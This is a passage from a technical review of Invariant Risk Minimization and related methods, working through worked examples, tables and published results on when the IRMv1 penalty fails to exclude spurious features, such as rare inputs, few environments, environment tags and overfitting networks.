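When β is small, the β² term in the gradient is negligible, and the penalty is approximately β² · E_e[h · Y]². Here E_e[h · Y] measures how strongly h is associated with the label in environment e. The average penalty over environments is therefore proportional to the mean squared association, so a feature can have a large penalty simply because it predicts well in every environment.

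In the two-bit example with α = 0.1, the association of X1 with the label is 0.8 in both environments, and its mean square is 0.64. For X2 the associations are 0.6 at β_e = 0.2 and 0.5 at β_e = 0.25 (β_e being the rate at which X2 differs from Y), and the mean square is 0.305. Close to zero, the invariant bit thus has more than twice the penalty of the spurious one. The order reverses only for larger outputs:

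| Coefficient β on the bit | Mean penalty of β · X1 | Mean penalty of β · X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000062 | 0.000029 |
| 0.4 | 0.0256 | 0.0040 |
| 0.67 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.0416 |

For every positive coefficient below 0.67, the penalty is higher for the invariant bit, X1, than for the other bit. It is lower for X1 only near the correct coefficient, 0.8.

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) derives this expansion as part of a comparison of many methods. It uses Landau theory, a tool from the physics of phase transitions that describes a system near a transition by the lowest powers of a small quantity, here the weight that a model gives to a feature. The paper compares IRMv1 with V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the risk across environments. When the predictor f = 0 has the same risk in every environment, as in the two-bit example, the leading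 term of V-REx is β² times the variance of E_e[h · Y] across environments. Near zero, V-REx therefore measures how much the relation between h and Y changes across environments, whereas IRMv1 measures how strong it is. The variance of E_e[h · Y] is 0 for X1 and 0.0025 for X2.

Wang and colleagues' second result concerns models in which the weight on a feature is the product of two trained parameters, as in a two-layer network. Near zero, the leading term of the IRMv1 penalty is fourth order in the parameters, while the reduction in risk from starting to use a feature is second order. At any finite λ, the penalty is therefore too weak to keep the model from starting to use a spurious feature, and it can only limit how much weight the feature gets. Methods that match the average features across environments have a second-order penalty and can remove a feature at a finite λ. Wang and colleagues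 checked these predictions by training two-parameter models and networks on synthetic data. They predicted that under IRMv1 the weight on the spurious feature need not fall steadily as λ rises and may drop sharply at large λ. The trained two-parameter models did show non-monotonic paths.

In the two-bit example, if only predictors of the form βX2 are allowed, the best coefficient drops sharply as λ grows. No non-zero β makes both derivatives vanish, but at β = 0.55, the ERM solution for this family, the mean penalty is only about 0.00076 and the risk is 0.151 lower than at β = 0. The objective's minimum therefore stays near 0.55 until λ reaches about 200, then jumps to about 0.005. Gradual training would not follow this jump, because the penalty itself has a local minimum near 0.545, and an optimizer that starts from ERM stays there however large λ becomes.

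The same shape can trap training on the invariant bit, X1. For predictors of the form a · X1, the objective has a second local minimum near a = 0 once λ exceeds 6.25. At λ = 100 this minimum is at a = 0.006, and the penalty forms a barrier between it and the correct solution, a = 0.8. A network that starts with small outputs and a large λ can therefore get stuck at a nearly constant prediction.

An optimizer can escape this trap if the model can add a constant to its output. Every predictor v0 + v1 · X1 with v0² + v1² = 0.8 · v1 has zero penalty. These predictors form a circle that connects f = 0 to 0.8 · X1, and the risk falls steadily along it as v1 grows. But the optimizer has to find this path, which requires temporarily adding a constant that doesn't help prediction. Starting with a small λ is a simpler way to avoid the trap. Kamath and colleagues start their Colored MNIST experiments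 with λ = 1. This is below the limit of 6.25, so in the two-bit model with α = 0.1 it would let the coefficient on X1 grow without a barrier.

### Large margins under the logistic loss

For the logistic loss there is no exact counterpart of the formula for g_e², but when the best multiplier is close to 1, a similar relation holds approximately:

g_e² ≈ 2 · E_e[f² · σ(f) · (1 − σ(f))] · Δ_e.

The expectation is again the second derivative of the risk in w. For squared error, it grows without limit as the outputs grow. For the logistic loss, it cannot exceed 0.44, a value it reaches when all outputs have an absolute value of about 2.4. It shrinks towards zero as the outputs get smaller, because of the factor f², and as they get larger, because the sigmoid flattens. Under the logistic loss, a violation of a given size therefore adds little to the penalty when the outputs are very small or very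 large.

The upper end is the more important one in practice. Suppose that a predictor is right on every training point and has the same margin m everywhere. Then

g_e = −m/(1 + e^m).

Since no label contradicts the predictor, raising the multiplier always lowers the risk, and the whole risk counts as excess risk from rescaling.

| Margin on every point | Risk, all of it excess | g_e² |
|---|---|---|
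| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.0023 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.072 |
| 1.28 | 0.245 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 |

The penalty is largest at a margin of 1.28 and falls on both sides. The penalties at margins of 0.1 and 5 differ by a factor of about two, although the predictor gives the correct label a probability near 1/2 at the first margin and near 1 at the second. At a margin of 10, g_e² is about 2 · 10⁻⁷.

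With λ = 100,000, a margin of 10 still adds 0.02 per environment to the objective, about 450 times the risk. The easiest way to reduce this term is to increase the margin. At a margin of 15, the squared derivative is about 10,000 times smaller than at 10, and the penalty term falls to 0.000002. A large λ thus pushes such a predictor towards larger outputs, whichever features it uses. A model that reads the digit and a model that reads the colour have the same penalty if both are right on every training point with the same margin.

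This calculation holds only if the predictor makes no mistakes. If one label in a thousand contradicts a predictor with outputs of ±10, g_e rises to about 0.0095 and its square to 0.00009, more than 400 times the squared value without mistakes. Under the logistic loss, a confident error contributes its full margin to g_e, while a confident correct answer contributes almost nothing. Huh and Baidya make a related objection to the condition g_e = 0, which for this loss means that E_e[f · T] = E_e[f · σ(f)]. The second expectation depends on how the outputs are distributed in environment e, so the condition does not require E_e[f · T] to be the same in every environment.

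In the population version of classic Colored MNIST, no predictor can classify every example correctly, because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. On a finite training set, a large enough network can reach perfect accuracy by memorizing the flipped labels, and its penalty then almost disappears.

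## Rare inputs and finite training data

The penalty also depends on how common the inputs are on which a predictor breaks invariance. Suppose that in the two-bit version of classic Colored MNIST, with α = 0.25 and training environments at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a mark appears on a small fraction p of the inputs, independently of everything else. The mark could represent photographs from a rare type of camera. Let f be the invariant predictor, 0.5 · X1, on unmarked inputs and the ERM predictor, 0.29 · X1 + 0.60 · X2, on marked ones.

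The unmarked inputs contribute nothing to g_e. The marked ones contribute p times the derivative of ERM, which is −0.042 in the first environment and +0.042 in the second. The two squared derivatives therefore sum to 0.0036 · p², while the total training risk falls by 0.314 · p. The reward for using the colour is proportional to p and the cost to p², so f has a lower IRMv1 objective than the invariant predictor whenever

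λ < 87/p.

If one input in a thousand carries the mark, f has the lower IRMv1 objective at every λ up to 87,000. But f violates exact invariance however small the fraction p of marked inputs is, because it outputs 0.889 only on marked inputs whose two bits agree. The labels on those inputs average 0.929 in one environment and 0.846 in the other. If the rare camera becomes the usual one at test time and the colours reverse (β = 0.9), f's risk rises from about 0.375 to 0.985.

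### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that with many spurious features no mark is needed, because almost every input from a distant environment is one that training would hardly ever produce. In their model the label Y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The invariant features Z and the d spurious features S are Gaussian given the label:

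Z ~ N(Y · μ, σ² I)

S ~ N(Y · μ_e, σ_e² I)

Only μ_e and σ_e vary between environments. The model observes some function of Z and S, possibly a very complicated one, from which it is possible to recover both. The best predictor that ignores S has the score

r(Z) = 2μ · Z/σ² + log(η/(1 − η)),

and ERM uses r(Z) + u · S, where one coefficient vector u has to serve all the training environments.

Now draw a ball of radius σ_e · √(2d) around μ_e and another around −μ_e for each training environment. (Any factor above 1 can replace the 2.) The constructed predictor is

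f = r(Z) if S lies in one of the balls,

f = r(Z) + u · S otherwise.

The squared distance of S from its own centre averages σ_e² · d, so nearly all training points lie inside. Rosenfeld and colleagues bound the fraction outside by exp(−d/8). The bound is generous, as a comparison with the exact probability that a point leaves the ball around its own centre shows:

| Spurious features d | Bound exp(−d/8) | Exact probability | Examples needed to expect one such point |
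|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 50 | 0.0019 | 0.000035 | 29,000 |
| 100 | 0.0000037 | 0.000000012 | 85 million |
| 200 | 1.4 · 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 · 10⁻¹⁵ | 540 trillion |

Inside the balls f is correct on average in every environment. The balls come in symmetric pairs, so landing in one carries no information about the label. Outside, the error in the predicted probability is at most 1, so the derivative of the risk with respect to the classifier's coefficients is at most proportional to the fraction p of points there. Its squared length is of order p² · (c · d + M), where c is a constant and M is the average squared length of the vectors μ_e, for σ_e = 1. (The published proof takes the derivative for the invariant features to be exactly zero. That need not hold outside the balls, but this part is also at most proportional to p.)

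Rosenfeld and colleagues penalize the gradient for the whole coefficient vector, whereas IRMv1 uses the single number g_e. The result also applies to IRMv1 because, by the chain rule, g_e is the dot product of the coefficient vector and that gradient, so g_e² is at most the squared length of the coefficient vector times their penalty.

The exact constraint rejects f because Gaussian noise occasionally puts a training point outside the balls. There the best coefficients on S, 2μ_e/σ_e², differ between environments, but f uses the same u in all of them. A finite λ doesn't rule f out, for the same reason as with the rare camera. ERM usually has the lower risk on the outside points, so f reduces the risk by an amount proportional to p and incurs a penalty proportional to λ · p². The λ needed to make f unattractive therefore grows exponentially with d. A sample of realistic size would not separate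 f from the invariant predictor either. With 100 spurious features and a million training images, the sample will almost certainly contain no outside point, so the two predictors will have identical outputs on all the data.

On a distant environment, the two predictors differ almost everywhere. Suppose there are 100 spurious features with variance 1, and the label shifts each of them by ±1 in one training environment and by ±0.9 in the other. At test time, the label shifts each by ±3 in the opposite direction. The nearest ball has radius 14.1 and its centre is 20 away from the test mean, so an input would have to lie almost six standard deviations from that mean, in the direction of the ball's centre, to reach it. The predictor therefore matches ERM on all but a few inputs in a billion, and u · S adds a score of about 570 in the wrong direction.

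The general theorem gives a similar result. If the test mean is far enough from every centre, f equals ERM on nearly all test inputs. If the test mean is also a large enough reversed combination of the training means, and ERM's coefficients suit each training environment reasonably well, then f's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction for test inputs that still fall in a ball.

If the label shifts each feature by 1 in the opposite direction, the failure does not occur, because the inputs fall in the ball around −μ_e, where f ignores S. The failure requires a test environment outside the region that the training data cover. Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize the training ones. The objection applies to exact invariance too, because the exact constraint covers only inputs that occur in training.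 If the training noise never left the balls, f would satisfy that constraint.

The theorem is about the objective and doesn't show whether gradient descent would find such a predictor. But the predictor is hard to exclude by changing the penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the 0–1 risk of f can vary across environments by at most p, so a penalty on the variance of that risk is at most p²/4.

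### Three slightly perturbed environments

In the Gaussian construction the exact constraint has the right answer and the penalty does not. Sampling error can reverse this. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments with (α, β) equal to (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), for which both the exact objective and the scalar constraint select 0.5 · X1. They then changed the numbers slightly, to imitate what a finite sample would show:

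(0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195), (0.251, 0.302).

Errors of this size are typical of several thousand examples per environment.

On the perturbed environments, the scalar constraint leaves only f = 0. For a predictor v · X1 with v ≠ 0, a zero penalty requires v = 1 − 2α, which is 0.51 in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third. Adding X2, a constant or the product X1 · X2 does not produce another solution. Exact invariance also leaves only f = 0, and on a real sample it would rule out even that, because the average label would differ slightly between environments.

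IRMv1 tolerates the mismatch. Kamath and colleagues report similar results on both sets of environments for small λ, until the solution on the perturbed set abruptly becomes the zero predictor. Minimizing the objective over odd predictors with half squared error gives:

| λ | Original environments | Perturbed environments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.35 · X1 + 0.49 · X2 | 0.35 · X1 + 0.49 · X2 |
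| 1,000 | 0.52 · X1 + 0.03 · X2 | 0.50 · X1 + 0.01 · X2 |
| 9,000 | 0.50 · X1 + 0.00 · X2 | 0.48 · X1 − 0.02 · X2 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 · X1 + 0.00 · X2 | close to 0 |

The minimizer of the IRMv1 objective jumps from a predictor that uses X1 to the null predictor at λ ≈ 9,700, where the penalty for X1's slightly unequal coefficients begins to exceed the reduction in risk from using X1.

A model that can add a constant to its output loses the invariant feature gradually rather than in a jump, and the loss starts at a smaller λ. For predictors of the form v0 + v1 · X1, the best v1 starts to fall from 0.5 once λ exceeds about 3,700, and from then on it is roughly 1,850/λ. At λ = 37,000 it is only 0.05.

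The useful range of λ therefore has an upper limit that depends on the amount of data. With n examples per environment, the squared derivatives at the best nonzero predictor shrink in proportion to 1/n, while the reduction in risk from using X1 stays the same, so the λ at which IRMv1 stops using X1 grows in proportion to n. Kamath and colleagues make the corresponding point about limits. Raising λ on a fixed sample leads to the scalar constraint and probably to a useless predictor, while adding data at a fixed λ leads to the population version of IRMv1. To reach the invariant predictor, λ has to grow with the sample, but not too fast.

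At a finite λ, sampling error adds to the advantage in training risk that f1, the non-invariant predictor with zero penalty in the main two-bit example, already has. When α differs slightly between environments, the derivatives of f1 are no longer exactly zero, so a hard constraint would exclude it, but the derivatives of the invariant predictor, 0.8 · X1, change more. An error of 0.005 in α changes the derivative g_e by about 0.004 for f1 and by 0.008 for 0.8 · X1, which makes the squared derivative of the invariant predictor about four times as large. An error in β changes neither derivative to first order.

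### Constraints with slack

Another option is to keep the constraint but allow a small violation. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) minimize the risk over all predictors for which the average of g_e² across environments is at most ε. In the perturbed example, an ε of about 0.000017 is enough to allow 0.5 · X1 again. On the original environments, the same ε also allows predictors with a coefficient of up to 0.05 on X2, so tolerating sampling error reduces some of the protection against the spurious feature.

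Their theorems give the number of examples this takes. The general result covers a finite set of H candidate predictors and requires enough data to determine whether each candidate's true penalty is above or below the threshold ε. If the closest penalty is κ away from the threshold, the number of examples has to grow as 1/κ², and κ is normally no larger than ε.

A second result covers linear models in which some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it, as X2 does in the linear example. With more than

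(16 · L⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ)

examples, where L bounds the derivative of the loss on a single example, every solution lies within √ε of the ideal coefficients with probability at least 1 − δ. ERM stays biased in this setting even with unlimited data. When the relation between all the features and the label is the same everywhere, both methods reach the right answer with about the same amount of data.

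Halving the distance to the ideal coefficients means dividing ε by 4, which requires 16 times as much data. If outputs and labels lie between −1 and 1, L can be as large as 2. With L = 2, ε = 0.01, a thousand candidates and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 27 million examples to guarantee a distance of 0.1. The formula shows how the requirement scales but is of little use for choosing a sample size.

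The assumptions also remove two of the earlier difficulties. Every candidate's coefficients must have a minimum length, which rules out the null predictor. The environments must also be numerous and varied enough that a small penalty forces the coefficients close to the ideal ones. This excludes cases where a non-invariant predictor has zero penalty, as f1 does, and so satisfies the constraint however small the slack.

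Ahuja and colleagues tested the predictions on four variants of Colored MNIST with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples. IRM and ERM had similar errors in the variant where the relation between image and label did not change, and IRM had lower errors in the other three. IRM's advantage was least useful in practice when a hidden common cause linked colour and label, because its test error of 0.45 was lower than ERM's 0.7 but only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

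Kamath and colleagues propose relaxing the exact constraint instead, by requiring the classifier to come within ε of the lowest risk in each environment. This would measure violations in units of risk and would exclude f1 for small enough ε. They describe implementing this in practice as an open challenge.

### Noise in the estimated penalty

The bias from squaring a batch estimate of g_e depends on the size of the batch. For half squared error, the derivative on one example is

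ψ = f · (f − Y),

and g_e is its expectation. Let ĝ be the average of ψ over B independent examples. Its variance is Var(ψ)/B, so

E[ĝ²] = g_e² + Var(ψ)/B.

For the invariant predictor 0.5 · X1 in the two-bit version of classic Colored MNIST, the per-example derivative ψ is −0.25 when X1 matches the label and 0.75 when it does not. It has mean zero and variance 0.1875. With batches of 100, the squared batch mean of ψ is 0.0019 on average, although the true penalty is zero. That average is as large as the true squared derivative of the ERM predictor, which relies mainly on colour.

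The bias also favours small outputs, because ψ is always 0 for the null predictor f = 0. Compared with the null predictor, 0.5 · X1 lowers the risk by 0.125 per environment. With batches of 100, the bias adds λ · 0.0019 per environment to its expected objective, so the null predictor has the lower expected objective once λ exceeds about 67.

The product of two independent batch averages, which the 2019 paper uses, avoids this bias, since

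E[ĝ₁ · ĝ₂] = E[ĝ₁] · E[ĝ₂] = g_e².

The product of the two batch gradients is still noisy. At the invariant predictor, with two batches of 100, its standard deviation is 0.0019, as large as the bias it removes, and it is negative about half the time. This noise averages out over many training steps, but the bias would not.

Using two batches removes only the noise from splitting the data. Both batches come from the same fixed training set, so the product of their derivatives estimates the squared derivative on that set. For a given predictor, this exceeds g_e² by Var(ψ)/n on average. With 7,500 examples per environment, the excess is 0.000025, similar to the squared derivatives that drove IRMv1 to the null predictor in the perturbed example.

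The bias is largest with a batch of one, where the penalty becomes the average of ψ². *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that this average is never smaller than g_e², and the difference is the variance of ψ. The paper uses the average because, unlike g_e², it is linear in the data distribution, so the method can combine the penalties of several environments into those of imagined ones. However, an exactly invariant predictor no longer has zero penalty when the labels are noisy. For example, the average is 0.1875 for 0.5 · X1.

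### Networks that fit every training point

A large network does not stay fixed while the data vary, as the calculation of the bias assumes. It adapts to the sample, and it can make the penalty small by fitting the sample well. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* states this as a theorem. If the total training risk is at most δ, and the derivative of the risk with respect to the multiplier w changes by at most L per unit of w, then in every training environment

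g_e² ≤ 2 · L · δ.

For half squared error, this bound follows from g_e² = 2 · E_e[f²] · Δ_e, because Δ_e, the removable part of the risk, cannot exceed the whole risk. The bound holds whichever features the network uses.

Arjovsky and colleagues expected invariance to help in the over-parameterized case. They discuss a problem in which predicting the label from its cause takes a large model and predicting it from its effect takes only a small one, and they argue that a method based on invariance should still identify the cause. This assumes that the penalty differs between the two regressions, but it no longer does once both fit the training data perfectly.

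*Malign Overfitting* (2022) studies this situation for linear models that can separate their training data without error, using losses such as the logistic. It shows that the penalty then favours solutions with large margins, which agrees with the vanishing logistic derivative described earlier. Ordinary training with the logistic loss also tends towards large margins on such data, so the penalty no longer steers training towards a different kind of solution.

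Researchers responded in 2022 by restricting the model or averaging over models. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* describes two of these methods. Bayesian IRM, by Lin and colleagues, uses Bayesian inference to encourage invariance of the posterior distributions, which reduces dependence on one overfitted solution. Sparse IRM, by Zhou and colleagues, prunes the network so that it lacks the capacity to fit everything. *RELand* (2023), a system that estimates the risk of landmines, describes the pruning as a learned random mask that filters out spurious features. Its designers took the simpler approach of building a small model from the start, with a single mask over the input features.

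### What IRMv1 achieves in large networks

The 2025 extrapolation paper also tested IRMv1 with a ResNet-18, a standard image network large enough to overfit these datasets. The figures are percent accuracy in test environments.

| Dataset | What changes between environments | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | relation of colour to label | 30.9 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| Colored FashionMNIST | relation of colour to label | 28.4 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
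| PACS | artistic style | 76.7 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| VLCS | source of the photographs | 57.7 | 58.4 | 56.7 |

IRMv1 beats ERM by 20 points on average, but the whole gain comes from the two datasets with artificial colours. On the other two, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Calibration error in the test environments follows the same pattern, falling from 57.9 with ERM to 10.4 with IRMv1 on Colored MNIST but rising from 12.8 to 14.7 on PACS. These results fit with a 2020 benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which the paper cites as finding that IRMv1 and its variants often fail to beat a well-tuned ERM.

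On Colored MNIST, the researchers recorded the penalty over the last 50 passes through the data. IRMv1's penalty came close to zero, while their own modified penalties stayed higher and gave better test accuracy. They take this as evidence that IRMv1 overfits its penalty to the training environments. The evidence is only suggestive, because the modified penalties reached 68.1% and 66.8%, a few points above IRMv1's 64.7%. A network that had fallen back entirely on colour would have been much closer to ERM's 30.9%, so training a large network with the penalty can evidently have an effect even when the penalty ends up near zero.

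Similar training environments are a clearer problem. The paper repeated a version of the linear example with five causes and five effects of the label, where a number e sets the noise scale in each environment. It measured the mean squared error of the coefficients on the causes, whose true value is 1, so a model that ignored the causes would have an error of 1.

| Training environments | Error on the causes | Error on the effects |
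|---|---|---|
| e = 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| e = 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| e = 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 |

With the most similar pair of environments, the IRMv1 coefficients on the causes were further from the true values than zeros would have been. The model has only ten parameters, so memorization did not cause this failure. When the environments differ little, a predictor based on the effects is nearly optimal in both, so the derivatives that IRMv1 penalizes are small.

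Grunenwald and colleagues reported gains on text in 2026, but they had inserted the misleading cue themselves, as researchers had with the coloured images.

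## Wrong predictors that both objectives accept when environments are few

Exact invariance rejects f1, which the scalar constraint accepts no matter how many environments there are. But exact invariance still accepts other wrong predictors, whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment and changes only in environments outside the training set.

### Two spurious features and two environments

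Rosenfeld's Gaussian model gives a small example. The labels −1 and +1 are equally likely, there is one invariant feature Z ~ N(Y, 1), and there are two spurious features S1 and S2 with variance 1. Given Y = ±1, the means of (S1, S2) are

±(2, 1) in the first environment,

±(1, 2) in the second.

Neither spurious feature is invariant alone. For example, the log-odds of the label given S1 are 4 · S1 in the first environment and 2 · S1 in the second. But the sum T = S1 + S2 has mean 3Y and variance 2 in both, so T and Y have the same joint distribution in the two environments. The best classifier on T is therefore the same in both, even if the classifier can be any function of T. The same holds for Z and T together, and the best score is 2Z + 3T.

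ERM finds this predictor too. In the pooled data, the odds of Y = 1 given the spurious features are

(e^(2·S1 + S2) + e^(S1 + 2·S2)) / (e^(−2·S1 − S2) + e^(−S1 − 2·S2)) = e^(3·(S1 + S2)).

So 2Z + 3T minimizes the total logistic risk over all functions of the input and also satisfies the exact constraint. The exact objective, the scalar constraint and IRMv1 at every λ therefore all return the ERM predictor. Accuracies in percent are:

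| Predictor | Both training environments | Means ±(2, −1) | Means ∓(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Z (intended) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 3T | 98.3 | 76.0 | 1.7 |
| 2Z + 3T | 99.0 | 85.7 | 6.8 |

When the spurious relation reverses, the selected predictor falls from 99% to 7%.

Training on a third environment with means ±(2, −1) removes T. Any linear predictor f = v0 · Z + v1 · S1 + v2 · S2 has the same variance given Y in every environment, and its best multiplier is twice its mean for Y = 1 divided by that variance. A zero penalty therefore requires the mean to be the same in every environment. In the first two environments, this requires v1 = v2, so S1 and S2 together contribute 3 · v1 to the mean. In the third they contribute 2 · v1 − v1 = v1, so v1 must be zero. The only linear predictors with zero penalty in all three environments are f = 0 and f = 2Z.

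Some third environments would not rule out T. With means ±(3, 0) or ±(5, −2), T still has mean ±3 and passes. The points (3, 0) and (5, −2) lie on the line through (2, 1) and (1, 2), and T would stay invariant across any number of environments on that line.

### How many environments a linear representation needs

The example is an instance of a general result by Rosenfeld and colleagues. With d spurious features and E environments, a combination p · S has log-odds proportional to (p · μ_e)/σ_e², so it is invariant if this ratio is the same in every environment. Fixing the ratio gives one linear equation per environment in the d entries of p, so a solution exists whenever E ≤ d and the mean vectors are linearly independent. Adding p · S to the invariant features then lowers both the logistic risk and the error rate in every training environment, because p · S carries information about the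 label.

If p · S separates the classes better than the invariant features do, and the classes are not too unbalanced, a predictor that uses only spurious features makes fewer training errors than the intended one. In the example, T alone reaches 98.3% training accuracy, compared with 84.1% for Z.

Their theorem states that when E > d, and under conditions they call mild, every linear representation with a nonzero invariant classifier uses only invariant features. They conclude that the intended predictor is the global minimum of the constrained objective if and only if E > d.

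They checked the threshold by training with the gradient penalty on data with three invariant and six spurious features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features alone, and 99.8% using the spurious ones on data like the training data. In five runs, IRM behaved like ERM with up to six environments and failed when the spurious means changed sign. With more than six, it did much better after the sign change. With exactly six, it sometimes found the invariant solution, which they attribute to the wrong predictor being a single point in that case, and therefore hard for the optimizer to find. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned.

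The threshold is one environment too low when the noise variances differ. The proof needs two independent linear relations among the environment means, and d + 1 means in d dimensions normally have only one. If all variances are equal, one relation is enough, as in the example above. If they are not, a wrong predictor can survive. Take a single spurious feature, with S ~ N(Y, 1) in the first environment and S ~ N(2Y, 3) in the second, and let

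f = 2.414 · Z + S.

Given Y = 1, f has mean 3.414 and variance 6.828 in the first environment, and mean 4.414 and variance 8.828 in the second. The variance is twice the mean in both, so the log-odds of the label given f are exactly f. Thus f is exactly invariant with E = 2 and d = 1. It has 90.4% accuracy in the first environment and 93.1% in the second, compared with 84.1% for 2Z. Its accuracy would fall to 55.5% if the second environment's relation reversed. With d + 2 or more environments, the argument rules out such predictors for almost all means and variances.

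Arjovsky and colleagues had given an earlier count for regression in Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper. There the label depends linearly on hidden invariant variables, and the n observed inputs are a linear mixture of these and spurious ones. If a representation of rank r has a common best linear classifier in at least

n − r + n/r

training environments, and these are in linear general position, the classifier is optimal in all valid environments. General position means, roughly, that each environment contributes a vector computed from its second moments, and that these vectors always span more than n − r dimensions. They prove that only a set of measure zero fails this requirement. It excludes redundant environments, like those on the line above.

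The two counts differ most when the input is large. With three invariant and six spurious features observed directly, the ideal representation has rank 3, and the formula gives 9 environments, compared with 7 from Rosenfeld's threshold. For an image of 784 pixels and a representation of rank 10, it gives about 852, however few spurious features the image contains. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the theorem gives no lower bound and doesn't connect the rank to the objective, so it doesn't predict which representation training will find. Arjovsky and colleagues call their own count pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

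Other methods need fewer environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) estimates the spurious directions from how the class means move between environments. With k classes, each environment supplies k means instead of one, so the requirement drops from d + 1 to d/k + 1 environments, rounded up. Six spurious features and three classes, for example, require three environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) gives an algorithm that needs a logarithmic number of environments, in a model where the whole covariance matrix of the spurious features varies at random, so environments differ in more than their means.

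### Why the count does not carry over to neural networks

Rosenfeld's threshold covers linear representations only. Consider one spurious feature with variance 1 and means ±1 in one environment and ±2 in the other. The variances are equal and E = 2 exceeds d = 1, so no linear predictor that uses S passes. But define a feature

c(S) = the sign of S if |S| < 3, and the opposite sign otherwise.

The feature c(S) matches the label with probability 81.86% in both environments. The second environment has a stronger signal, but this is offset by more points beyond 3, where the rule gives the wrong sign. Moving the cutoff from 3 to about 3.0002 makes the two probabilities exactly equal, so the predictor 2Z + 1.51 · c(S) is exactly invariant in training. It is 89.4% accurate there, better than 2Z, but only 66.3% accurate if the spurious relation reverses. It satisfies the constraint on every input,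 whereas Rosenfeld's non-linear construction violates it on a few. Adding an environment with a third mean would rule out this predictor, but a rule with more cutoffs could be invariant across all three environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped for a non-linear version of their theorem, in which each environment would remove one degree of freedom from the set of possible representations. They could not find a suitable definition of general position and left the problem open.

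With finitely many possible inputs, the exact constraint does far better. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the probabilities vary analytically with some parameter, then for almost any two environments, the predictors invariant across those two are also invariant across the whole family. A finite input set has only finitely many groupings, and a grouping whose average label depends on the parameter will give different averages in almost any two environments. A continuous feature allows infinitely many groupings, so one can choose a grouping to fit the two environments, as the cutoff at 3 fits means of 1 and 2. Kamath and colleagues could not determine whether finitely many environments suffice for infinite input sets, though two are not enough in the Gaussian example.

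Even their finite result depends on the family of environments being regular. They give a continuous family of two-bit environments in which the invariant bit's error rate is 10% over the first quarter of the parameter's range and varies after that. Training on all the infinitely many environments in that first quarter would still accept a predictor that fails in later ones.

### Inputs that reveal their environment

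The exact constraint compares average labels only at feature values that occur in more than one environment. If the environments share no feature values, the constraint holds trivially.

Suppose every image in the two-bit version of classic Colored MNIST also carries a tag that identifies its environment, such as a watermark. A predictor can read the tag and output the best prediction for that environment:

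| Tag | Digit and colour agree | Digit and colour disagree |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.929 | −0.5 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.846 | −0.143 |

The entries are the outputs for X1 = 1, and they change sign for X1 = −1. This is the ERM predictor on the tagged data. Each output equals the average label of the inputs that receive it, so the predictor is exactly invariant and its g_e is zero in both environments. Its average risk is 0.212, compared with 0.375 for the intended predictor 0.5 · X1, so both objectives select it. Adding more environments doesn't help if each has its own tag. If the colours reverse at test time (β = 0.9) and the images carry the first tag, the predictor's risk is 1.18, compared with 0.985 for ERM without the tag.

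Networks can find such tags without anyone adding them. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeGrave and colleagues, which showed that models trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on cues such as the source of the data. Ahuja and colleagues argue that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the environments overlap substantially.

A little overlap between the environments is enough to rule out the predictor above under the exact constraint, but not under IRMv1. If 1% of the images in each environment carry the other environment's tag, the predictor violates exact invariance on those images. But the derivatives that IRMv1 penalizes are only about −0.0006 and 0.0011, and the predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than 0.5 · X1 for every λ below about 195,000.

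### When the exact objective picks the worse invariant predictor

More than one predictor can be invariant across all environments, including the unseen ones, and the training risk may favour the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two features that take the values −1, 0 and 1. X1 takes each value with probability 1/3 in every environment. X2 depends on a parameter θ between −1/6 and 1/3: it is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and −1 or 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each. They choose the label probabilities so that in every environment

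E[Y | X1] = 0.3 · X1 and E[Y | X2] = 0.3 · X2,

while the average label given both features changes with θ. To find the invariant predictors, they had a program check all 511 non-empty sets of inputs. The average label is constant across environments for 37 of these sets, and constant and different from zero for only 6. An invariant predictor can therefore use X1 or X2, but not both. The two candidates have the risks

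0.3 · X1: 0.47

0.3 · X2: 0.47 + 0.09 · θ

If every training environment has a negative θ, the predictor 0.3 · X2 has the lower risk in each of them, and the exact objective selects it. Although the relation between X2 and the label never changes, X2 is almost always 0 as θ approaches 1/3, so the predictor's risk approaches 0.5, no better than the null predictor's. Adding training environments corrects the choice only if it raises the average θ above zero.

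The relaxation does better in this problem. Among linear predictors, the scalar constraint selects 0.3 · (X1 + X2), which is not exactly invariant but has g_e = 0 for every θ. This predictor's risk is 0.44 + 0.09 · θ, which is lower than the risk of either exactly invariant predictor in every environment of the family.

Kamath and colleagues point out that requiring the joint distribution of Y and φ(X) to be the same in every environment would select X1. They consider this requirement too strict in general, because no representation can satisfy it when the label proportions differ between environments.

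### Telling the cases apart

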